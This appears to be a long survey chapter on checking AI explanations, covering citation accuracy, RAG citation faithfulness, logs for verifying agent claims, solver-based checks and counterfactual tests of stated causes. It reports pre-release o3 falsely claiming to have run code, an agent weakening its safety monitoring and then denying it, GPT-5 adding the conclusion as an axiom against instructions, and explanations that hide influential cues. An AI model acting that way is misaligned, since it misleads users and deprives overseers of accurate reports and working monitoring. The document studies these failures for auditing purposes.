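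Judges may also favour related models for other reasons. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs too highly, and that GPT and Claude judges tended to favour other models in their families. Weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs too low.

Some of a judge's apparent favouritism towards its own answers is ordinary error. A judge gives its worst answers to hard questions, and it is also more likely to misjudge answers to those questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own bad answer with how often it prefers an equally bad answer from another model, and counts only the difference as self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) makes a similar correction for whole families of models, since a family's outputs may score well simply because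 they are good.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a more worrying result for self-explanations. Language-model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with the model's reports about itself in a way that people's ratings of the same behaviour did not. Someone using only the automated judges could have concluded that the self-reports were accurate. Adding more automated judges does not solve this, because they share the bias. Revealing it requires human labels, and Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model separately.

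### Citation recall and precision

When an explanation has citations, a checker can also ask whether the cited pages support it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that are still in use:

- *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

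Suppose an explanation makes ten statements and has twelve citations. The cited pages fully support seven of the statements, so recall is 7/10, or 70 percent. Nine of the twelve citations support their statements, so precision is 9/12, or 75 percent. A system could raise its recall by citing every page on the web for every statement, but that would sharply lower its precision. Liu and colleagues therefore also combine the two by taking their harmonic mean, which is 72 percent here.

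A citation that supports only part of a sentence can still count as correct. In "Cycling improves heart health [1] and lowers cholesterol [2]", each cited page supports only one half. Together the pages support the whole sentence, so the sentence counts towards recall and both citations count towards precision. If one of the citations supported the whole sentence, a citation that supported only half would not count towards precision.

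In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people apply these measures to four search engines that write their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Average recall was 51.5 percent and average precision was 74.5 percent. Answers that people rated as more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some systems copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant to the question.

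### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, separates three questions that people tend to confuse when they see a list of sources: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose.

Software can easily test whether a cited web page exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to open the links that ten systems had cited. Between 5 and 18 percent did not open. To separate invented links from pages that had disappeared, they looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy, although the archive misses some real pages. By this measure, 3 to 13 percent of all links were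 invented. The rate was higher for "deep research" systems, which run many searches and write long reports, than for models with ordinary web search (10.7 against 4.8 percent).

This problem is largely fixable. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that runs the same test, so that the models could replace bad links before answering. The share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, and to below 1 percent for the other two. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. The tool could not classify 10 to 20 percent of links, often because a website blocked automated visits.

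Support is harder to establish. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine search and deep research systems. They split each answer into statements and built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid recorded which sources each statement cited, and the other recorded which sources actually supported it. Citation accuracy, which is close to Liu and colleagues' precision, is the share of citations in the first grid that also appear in the second. A statement is unsupported if no source on the system's list supports it. Some of the results from August 2025 were as follows:

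| System | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

More than half of Perplexity's citations were accurate, but almost none of its relevant statements had support, so a reader who checks a few links can overestimate how well its answers are supported.

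These numbers are only approximate. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels on 100 test cases, and about 15 percent of the sources could not be read. The default judge was GPT-5, and a GPT-5 system scored best. Bias towards GPT-5 cannot fully explain that result, though, because the same judge gave poor scores to GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

Hirsch and colleagues traced such errors to their origin in three open-source deep research systems. In these systems, several AI agents pass information along. Some search, others write notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. The method compares each agent's output only with what that agent received. It distinguishes content the input does not support, reliance on uncited input, uncited output, and output with too few citations. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent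 of their sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that summarised all the results of a search made mistakes in 62 percent of its sentences.

The orchestrator introduced 85 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31 percent of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported content, and the rest were citation mistakes. A statement without adequate citations may therefore still be correct, and the system may even have found the right source but failed to cite it correctly. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and giving it the original source text instead of other agents' notes raised citation recall by 5 percent.

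In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) present SourceCheckup, an automated method for checking whether cited sources support medical answers. They applied it to seven models, using 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50 to 90 percent of responses contained something that their sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support, but nearly half of responses were not fully supported, because a single unsupported statement is enough to put a response in that group.

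In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026), five people each asked ChatGPT for references on the same 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines. They compared the resulting 2,736 references with PubMed, a database of medical research. They classed 7 percent as fabricated, though this included any real study that PubMed does not index. Only 49 percent were correct in every detail. The other errors included identification numbers with a wrong digit and titles that combined parts of two studies. Bernstein and colleagues did not check whether the studies supported the recommendations, so they treat 49 percent as an upper limit on the share of reliable citations.

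The reliability of citations also varies with the type of source. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* reports that, in one test condition, about 62 percent of GPT-5's citations of journal articles passed every check, compared with 36 percent of its citations of books.

### Whether the answer came from the cited source

A citation can pass all these checks and still misrepresent where the answer came from. For example, a model may answer "Berlin" from memory and then attach a page that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls this *post-rationalization*. By its definition, a citation is faithful only if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Recall and precision test only whether the document supports the statement.

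Some systems cannot meet the third condition because they write the whole answer before searching for pages to cite, so the pages cannot have influenced it. If a system reads documents before answering, its citations may be faithful, but a tester can find out only by changing the documents.

The simplest change is to remove the cited document. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for a document d and a claim c:

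CAS(d, c) = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed)

Suppose a model makes a claim in 19 of 20 runs with the document and in 18 of 20 without it. The score is 0.05, so the claim hardly depends on the document. If the model instead makes the claim in 3 of 20 runs without the document, the score is 0.80.

A low score can have more than one cause. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model used one of them, so the tester should also remove both together. The score may also be low because the model read the fact in the document but could have recalled it from training. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that trust depends on whether the output would change if the document were unavailable. That is a good reason to use the score, but whether the output would change is a different question from which source the model used.

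A tester can alter the document to check whether the model's answer came from it or from memory. Suppose they change the guideline's threshold from 65 to 70. If the model now answers 70, it must have taken the number from the document. If it still answers 65 and cites the altered guideline, the citation is wrong and the number came from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* allows for a third result, in which the model answers 65 but cites another document or openly relies on its memory. That result would not count against its original citation.

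The same paper describes another test, in which words are planted in a document that should not be cited. The model, Command R+, first answered questions with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase from each answer, usually two to four tokens long, added it to another document, and ran the model again. In the cases where the original statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if it was a random document, 57 percent if it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55 percent if the model had already cited it for something else.

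*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeated the test with smaller models and added a control with no planted words. In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still available.

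The control undermines the version of the test that uses documents already cited for another statement. Models cited these documents every time without planted words, but only 79 to 90 percent of the time with them. The original study had no such control for its 55 percent result, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of planting. Planting did affect citations of relevant documents with no earlier citation, but the effect was much smaller than 57 percent. The untrained baseline model moved its citation to the document with planted words in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. The two studies used different models and counting rules, and it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the gap.

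*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* goes too far in concluding that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but a model that cites a document because of planted words may still have used the right one when nobody had altered the others. *The Deterministic Horizon* similarly repeats the 57 percent figure as a finding about current systems, although it comes from one model and deliberately altered documents.

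### Comparing reported actions with records

Many AI systems now act as agents, which run programs, edit files and search the web. They report this work in claims such as "I ran the code" or "I checked the file". A checker can compare each claim with the files and with a *log*, a record of events that the surrounding software keeps.

| Claim | What the log should contain | What other evidence could show |
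|---|---|---|
| "I ran the code" | The code, its output, and a time before the answer | The same output when someone else runs the code |
| "I checked the file" | A read of that file and the content it returned | Usually nothing, since reading does not change a file |
| "I corrected the file" | A write to that file | A difference between the old and new versions |
| "I searched the web" | The query and the results | The pages, if they have not changed since |

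The order of events in a log matters as much as whether they appear there. Suppose an agent reports that it fixed a program and that all 12 tests passed. The log shows three tests failing at 14:02, a change to the program at 14:05, and all 12 tests passing at 14:07. The report appears to be true, but if the agent changed the program again at 14:10, the final version is untested. To confirm which version a test used, the checker can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that almost certainly change when the contents do.

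Even when a log shows that an agent opened a page, the page may not support the agent's conclusion. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each important claim to specific evidence, because a record of actions alone does not show how the evidence bears on the claim.

The best-known investigation of invented actions is *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. They tested a version of OpenAI's o3 model before its release. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, so the testers knew without checking a log that any claim to have run code was false. They wrote some conversations themselves and used another AI model to generate many more.

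The pre-release o3 often falsely claimed to have run code. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number, and o3 gave a number that it said it had tested with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying error, then said it could not recover the real prime because it had closed the Python session. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a MacBook Pro. Transluce found that OpenAI's other reasoning models also made false claims of this kind, more often than OpenAI's GPT models did.

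Transluce suggests several possible causes. Training that rewards correct final answers may do nothing to discourage false accounts of how the model reached them. The software also removed o3's earlier reasoning from the conversation before each new reply, so when a user asked how it had found a number, the model could not consult that reasoning and may have made up a plausible explanation.

These tests do not show how often the public version of o3 invented actions, because the testers were looking for failures and OpenAI gave the released model working tools for running code and browsing the web. But a model with access to a tool does not always use it, and only a log could show whether the released model did so in a particular case.

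ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had found a newer agent weakening its safety monitoring and then falsely denying it.

### What makes a log trustworthy

A log is an external check only if the agent does not write it. The program that carries out the agent's commands should record each one, with its time, exact input and result. A progress file that the agent writes is another self-explanation, even if it looks like a log. The agent also must not be able to edit the log or switch it off, so the log should be stored where the agent has no permission to change it.

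A hash chain makes later tampering visible. Each entry e_i gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here H is the function that computes the hash. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and repairing the chain means recalculating every hash that follows. Anyone who kept a separate copy of the latest hash will then see that the chain has changed.

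A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged, such as an action by a second program that the agent started. Testers can look for such gaps by performing known actions through every route the agent can use, including the command line, the browser and any programs it can start, and checking that each action appears in the log. If they all appear, a missing entry is strong evidence against an agent's claim that it ran the code. If the log hasn't been tested, the entry may be missing because the code ran where the log could not record it.

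## Checking the argument by running it or proving it

In the heart-disease example, a reader could see that the conclusion did not follow from the premises. Longer arguments are harder to judge by reading, but software can check many of them once they have been rewritten in a form with exact rules. The verdict then comes from a program instead of the model that gave the explanation. But the program checks only the rewritten argument, and a language model usually does the rewriting.

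### From prose to something a machine can check

Most systems follow the same steps:

1. A model lists the premises, the intermediate steps and the conclusion of the rationale.
2. It translates them into code or formal logic, a task that researchers call *autoformalization*.
3. A program runs the code or tries to prove the conclusion.
4. If this fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

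Three kinds of program check the argument. An interpreter runs code, which suits calculations. A solver, such as Z3, determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, checks each step of a written proof against fixed rules.

To test whether a conclusion C follows from premises P₁ to Pₙ, a solver looks for a situation that makes this formula true:

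P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ∧ ¬C

The formula combines all the premises with the denial of the conclusion. If no situation makes the formula true, the argument is valid. Otherwise, the solver can return a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The solver may also run out of time without determining whether the argument is valid.

### A worked example

The following case is constructed. A shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. A customer bought a kettle on 3 March and returns it on 4 April. A chatbot replies that the kettle came back within 30 days, so a refund is due. A translation could be:

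- days = date of return − date of purchase
- if days ≤ 30, a refund is due

There are 28 days from 3 March to the end of the month and four more in April, which makes 32, so the rationale is wrong. The translated rule covers only returns within 30 days, so the solver can't use it to prove either answer for day 32. The shop surely means that it gives refunds *only* within 30 days, but the translator has to write that down before the solver can prove that no refund is due.

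Now suppose the customer returns the kettle on 1 April, after 29 days. The arithmetic is right, but the shop also requires a receipt, and the rationale does not mention one. If the translation includes the receipt condition, the solver returns a counterexample in which the customer has no receipt and gets no refund. A translator who worked from the rationale alone would leave that condition out, and the argument would pass.

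Finally, suppose a customer returns the kettle on 4 April with a receipt dated 3 March, but the rationale gives the purchase date as 10 March. The solver calculates that 25 days have passed and proves that a refund is due. It cannot detect the wrong date because it takes the premises as given.

### Running the explanation without the problem

In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) treats an explanation as a procedure that somebody else should be able to carry out. The explaining model writes a sequence of steps, each with an operation and its variables, and must not state the answer or any intermediate result. A second language model, the executor, receives only these steps and interprets them, while calculators and rule-based programs carry out the operations. If the result is the correct answer, Yang counts the explanation as trustworthy. Yang withholds the problem from the executor, which could otherwise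 solve it independently and hide a gap in the explanation.

For the kettle, the steps might be to count the days from 3 March to 4 April, grant the refund if there are at most 30, and refuse it otherwise. The count is 32, so the executor would refuse the refund, contradicting the chatbot.

Yang's main measure is execution consistency:

EC = N_joint / N_orig

N_orig is the number of problems the model originally answered correctly, and N_joint is the number of those that the executor also got right. Yang tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 problems from each of six benchmarks and averaged the results over four ways of prompting. Consistency was 98 percent for school arithmetic, 95 percent for both harder mathematics and reasoning about code, 86 percent for knowledge questions and 68 percent for a mixed set of reasoning tasks. It was 39 percent for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several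 documents.

On the mixed tasks, the prompt made a large difference to how often the executor could reproduce a correct answer. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and a method that asks for a plan first gave similar accuracy, 71.5 and 70.0 percent. But the executor failed to reproduce 4 percent of the correct answers with chain-of-thought prompting and 54 percent with the plan-first method.

If execution fails, the steps were not sufficient for this executor. On HotpotQA, the reason may be that a step required a fact the executor did not have. Yang's test also needs a known correct answer, which users seldom have, though they could compare the executor's answer with the model's. GPT-4.1-nano got 65 of the 200 mixed tasks wrong, but in about a quarter of these cases the executor reached the right answer using its steps. Either the model had not followed its own steps, or the executor, which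 is also a language model, had corrected them.

### Proving the explanation

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, checked explanations that people had written for existing datasets. In one example, the explanation that a violin is an instrument links the premise that a smiling woman is playing the violin to the conclusion that a woman is playing an instrument. A language model translates the explanation into axioms, and the premise and conclusion into a theorem. The theorem prover Isabelle reports any syntax errors, and the model corrects them. The model then writes a proof, which Isabelle checks. If a step fails, the model uses that step and the related sentences to rewrite the explanation. The process repeats for up to ten rounds.

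With GPT-4, the share of valid explanations rose from 36 to 84 percent on the simplest dataset. On two sets of science questions, it rose from 12 to 55 percent and from 2 to 37 percent. Many explanations failed at first because of syntax errors in the translation, not bad logic. When GPT-4 did the translation for Llama 2, a weaker model, the share of explanations successfully refined on the simplest dataset rose from 7 to 65 percent. A successor, *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), analyses each sentence's grammar before translating it and needs 31 to 59 percent fewer model calls.

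However, repairing an explanation produces a new one, and even if the new one is valid, that does not show that the original was sound. An auditor therefore needs the verdict on the original.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, apply a solver to each step in a chain of thought. A model translates step i into a formula Fᵢ, and Z3 compares it with K, everything established so far:

- If K and ¬Fᵢ cannot both be true, the step follows.
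- If K and Fᵢ cannot both be true, the step is a contradiction.
- Otherwise, the model searches the question, the source document and common sense for a premise that would make the step follow. If it finds none, the step is "ungrounded".

A step that the model cannot translate is "untranslatable".

In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, and a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" does not follow from the birth year alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step passes. Feng and colleagues state that the claim "at most 15" would have counted as a contradiction. This seems to be a mistake. The added premise sets only an upper limit, and an age of 14 is consistent with both the premise and the claim, so the claim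 would be ungrounded, not contradictory.

They tested the method on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts and rules (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the check is some evidence that an answer is right, but failing it is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, since the figures imply that about 79 percent of the tax answers whose reasoning failed were still correct.

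*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) guards against a translator leaving out a condition because the rationale ignored it. One model call extracts the facts and constraints from the problem without seeing the reasoning, which would preserve the shop's receipt condition. A second call translates the reasoning. A program then checks the arithmetic and whatever constraints it can execute, and a language model judges the remaining inferences. With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking in every role and up to five rounds of repair, success on robot-planning tasks rose from 60 to 89 percent. On 30 competition mathematics problems, correct answers rose from 25 to 27.

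### Translations that change the meaning

A proof assistant can confirm that a translated statement is well formed, but not that it means the same as the original. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced a translation that Lean accepted for 87.2 percent of them. Human reviewers confirmed that for at least 23.8 percent of the statements, Lean had accepted a translation with the wrong meaning.

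One of these statements is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean translation is false, although it looks exact, because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the conditions but does not contain the identity.

Sending Lean's error messages back to the agent raised the share of translations that Lean accepted by 49 percentage points. The share that two language-model judges also accepted as faithful rose by only 27 points, so Lean's acceptance rate overstated the improvement.

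Newer models make far fewer such errors. Working without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote translations that Lean accepted 94 and 96 percent of the time, respectively. GPT-5.2, as the judge, rejected 54 of these as unfaithful, but a review by two newer models classed only four of the 54 as translation errors. The true number may be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. Opus 5.5 also helped to review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

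Small models are still bad at translating English into logic. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested three models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. Between 66 and 74 percent of the translations matched the reference on three standard benchmarks, but only 23 percent did on a set of long sentences. The models were also bad at judging whether a translation was correct. On the long sentences, two of them accepted nearly every correct translation but rejected only 5 and 10 percent of the incorrect ones.

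Clark and Katz replace the judge with a hand-built English grammar, which lists the possible readings of a sentence. "Every student read a book" has two, since the students may or may not have read the same book. Z3 checks whether the translation is equivalent to one of the readings. When Clark and Katz let a reasoning program answer only if every translated sentence had passed, all its answers were correct, but it answered only 26, 57 and 70 percent of the questions on the three benchmarks. They had written rules for the conventions of each benchmark, so coverage of ordinary prose would probably be lower.

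*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes another approach, which translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then uses a solver to compare the two formulas. Rules that failed this comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. A pass is less conclusive than a failure, because a model may make a mistake when translating in one direction and preserve it when translating back.

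*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) shows that even when the translation and the solver's result are fixed, the model can still make errors when describing that result in prose. Users should therefore be able to see the solver's own output.

### Premises that nobody checked

A model that cannot prove a conclusion may add a premise that makes the proof easy. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. When the models wrote the formal translation and the proof together, they showed no sign of systematic cheating and usually reported that they could not find a proof. But when the models had to settle the translation before proving the conclusion from it, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, against instructions. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, it had added the conclusion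 itself as an axiom.

In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to be tested is that it won the most in the last summer Olympics. The problem doesn't state that those Olympics were held in Tokyo. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly and then added the conclusion as an axiom, though it still reported its answer as "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Comparing the axioms before and after the proof reveals GPT-5's addition. It doesn't reveal DeepSeek-R1's error, because those axioms never changed, and the language-model judge missed that error too.

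VeriCoT adds premises by design and shows them to the user. A language-model judge accepted 84 to 93 percent of its common-sense premises, but a judge can only assess whether such a premise is reasonable. It is reasonable to assume that the customer kept the receipt, for example, but the assumption may be false. Somebody still has to check these premises against records, as with any other stated fact.

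Contradictory premises are especially dangerous because, in standard logic, anything follows from them. Kim and colleagues identified seven problems with contradictory premises in FOLIO, a widely used logic dataset. A solver can detect many such contradictions by first testing the premises on their own.

### Arguments that resist formal statement

Deductive logic requires the conclusion to hold in every case where the premises do. Many good arguments in medicine and everyday life only make a conclusion likely, so a solver would reject them. A translator can turn "probably" into "in more than half of such patients", but this is a new claim that needs data. For terms such as "reasonable care", the translator's choice of definition may decide the case.

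VeriCoT passed three times as many chains of thought about artificial rules as about tax law, although tax law consists largely of written rules. VeryTrace had less of an advantage on stories about family relationships, which require little calculation. It raised accuracy from 36 to 70 percent, but so did a method in which the model wrote and answered its own checking questions.

A checker therefore needs a separate result for arguments it could not assess, just as it does for factual claims on which a search finds no evidence.

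### A valid argument may not be the model's reason

Suppose the customer returns the kettle on 1 April with a receipt. The chatbot grants the refund and gives a correct argument from true premises, and the solver proves the conclusion. The chatbot might still grant refunds to anyone who sounds angry, and might have granted this one on 4 April too. The proof shows that the refund was due, but not why the chatbot granted it.

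Execution consistency measures whether the stated steps are enough to reach the answer, though Yang describes it as an audit of faithfulness. The model may have used other steps to produce the answer, and a faithful report of a bad argument fails the check.

A valid argument from true premises is enough when the user only needs to know whether the answer is right. A mathematician can accept a proof regardless of how the model found it, and a customer asking about a refund only needs to know whether a shop owes it. Such an argument is not enough for someone who wants to know how the system will treat the next customer, or whether it treats people equally. A bank may be able to prove that its policy permits it to refuse a loan, even though the model actually refused it because of the applicant's neighbourhood.

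Developers can narrow this gap by using the checked argument to produce the answer. In the question-answering test by Clark and Katz, a reasoning program derived each answer from the translated premises, so the derivation was how the system reached it. A shop could similarly have a model read the dates from the receipt and let a short program decide on the refund. The program's calculation would then be a faithful explanation of the decision, although the model could still misread the dates.

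## Testing stated causes by changing the input

The doctor could test the claim about age by changing the patient's age and running the model again. A bank that suspects that its model refuses loans because of where applicants live can do the same with the neighbourhood in an application. The changed input is called a *counterfactual*.

### From a reason to a prediction

If a model explains "I answered A because of X", it should give answer A less often when X is different. A tester can check this as follows:

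1. Write down what the explanation predicts, before running anything.
2. Edit X and leave the rest of the input alone.
3. Run both versions many times, each time in a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.
4. Compare how often the model gives answer A.
5. Run control edits. Some reword X without changing its meaning, and others change details that did not matter according to the explanation.

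The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of answer A in n runs of each version, chance alone typically moves the difference between them by about one standard error:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

With 30 runs of each version and rates near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference between the rates is 13 percentage points. A difference of 15 points could easily be chance, but a difference of 50 points almost certainly isn't.

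More runs do not correct for the model's sensitivity to wording, which Herrewijnen and colleagues say faithfulness tests rarely measure separately. If the harmless rewordings in step 5 change the rate as much as the edit to X does, the edit gives little evidence about X's effect on the answer.

If the rate does not change, the explanation is usually wrong. The exception is an answer with two causes, either of which would be enough, such as no income and large debts. The tester should therefore also remove both together, as with two documents that contain the same fact. If the rate does change, the stated cause may still be too broad. The neighbourhood might matter because of flood risk or because of who lives there, and the tester needs further edits to separate the two.

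### A function with misleading names

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this procedure and applied it mostly to real conversations. Their system is called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns

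Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min

For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, claiming that the function returns values from 2 to 9. When the parameters were called a and b instead of max and min, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The difference is 83 percentage points, with a standard error of 7.

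Renaming both parameters changes two things at once, and the mistake might also have had causes unrelated to the names. CHIVE therefore tried other edits:

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Original (max, min) | 87% |
| Both renamed (a, b) | 3% |
| Only max renamed (a, min) | 17% |
| Only min renamed (max, offset) | 7% |
| Descriptive names (multiplier, offset) | 10% |
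| Names that suggest limits (upper, lower) | 57% |
| A comment explains what the parameters do | 73% |
| The function without the surrounding script | 93% |
| The user asks Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

The pattern supports the explanation that names that sound like limits mislead Gemma, mainly when they occur together, and that the rest of the script is irrelevant. The last row fits this explanation less well. CHIVE's report treats it as evidence against the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code, because the mistake persisted. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, so the user's request clearly matters too.

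The explanation in this case came from the investigating model, Claude Opus 4.6, not from Gemma, but the test would have been the same if Gemma had offered it. In another case, the target model stated a cause itself. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, and the model picked it in all 30 responses. In its chain of thought, it attributed the choice to the show being a big hit. When the show was last on the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. That is about as often as it would come up if two shows were picked at random, so fame seems to have given it little advantage.

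### How CHIVE finds and screens its cases

The target model first writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts. The investigating model reads them and rates how unexpected the behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 5. It pursues behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30 percent of the responses. For each one, it writes a fixed yes-or-no question, such as whether the response gives the wrong range. It then tests 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, with 30 new responses to each, and a separate model answers the question for every response. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation, and CHIVE keeps explanations that average at least 8 over five judgments.

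Karvonen and colleagues use these experiments to build claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, leaving a gap to allow for chance variation. They also drop claims with a vague mechanism, claims whose edit changed several things at once, and claims that failed when another agent repeated the edit. About 90 percent passed this repeat test.

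An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, or $0.90 with fewer edits and ten responses to each, plus the cost of running the target model. This is cheap for a developer studying a recurring fault, but an investigation is too slow for a user who wants to check one answer quickly.

Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because many of CHIVE's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They use these effects to evaluate tools that read a model's internals and to train models to predict their own behaviour. The behaviours in CHIVE were selected for being frequent, surprising and clearly caused by something in the prompt, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often models misexplain themselves in general.

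### Planted cues

CHIVE has to search for causes, but most other studies avoid this by planting a cue, as Eftekharizadeh did with the "domain expert". In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that explanations could hide a model's tendency to agree with an answer the user had suggested. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

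Newer models' explanations still often omit such cues. Karvonen and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and added the user's own opinion. They also used multiple-choice questions with cues such as a Stanford professor's endorsement of an option. They then asked the models why they had answered as they did. When the cue had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B's explanations mentioned the cue in 1 percent of the forum cases and 9 percent of the multiple-choice cases. For the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, the figures were 0 and 38 percent.

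The larger model's explanations were still informative when they named the cue. On the multiple-choice questions, the model named the cue only 3 percent of the time when the cue agreed with the answer it would have given anyway. It was therefore about 13 times as likely to name the cue when the cue had changed its answer. An explanation that omitted the cue was weak evidence that the cue had not mattered, because the model omitted it in 62 percent of the cases where the cue had changed its answer.

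An explanation can omit a cue without being false. The professor's opinion might have led the model to generate more reasons for option B, and those reasons might have led to its answer. An explanation that gave only those reasons would be true but incomplete. An explanation is worse if it cites a factor that made no difference, and worse still if it states that the cue had no influence. A study that counts only mentions of the cue does not distinguish these cases.

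In CHIVE, a user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternate history with Woodrow Wilson as a fascist dictator, but the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, it made the character peace-seeking in 3 of 30. The chain of thought usually did not cover how to portray him, so it contained no false reason, but readers could not have learned from it that the famous name had overridden the user's request.

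Planted cues are also useless on a model that does not follow them. If a stronger model ignores a professor's suggested answer, its explanation is correct to leave the suggestion out. Testers who study only the few questions on which the cue still changes the answer will mostly be studying questions that are hard for the model. They should report how many cues they tried and how many changed an answer, and look for influences the model still follows.

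### Questions asked both ways round

Swapping the two things being compared adds no cue and keeps the question natural. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

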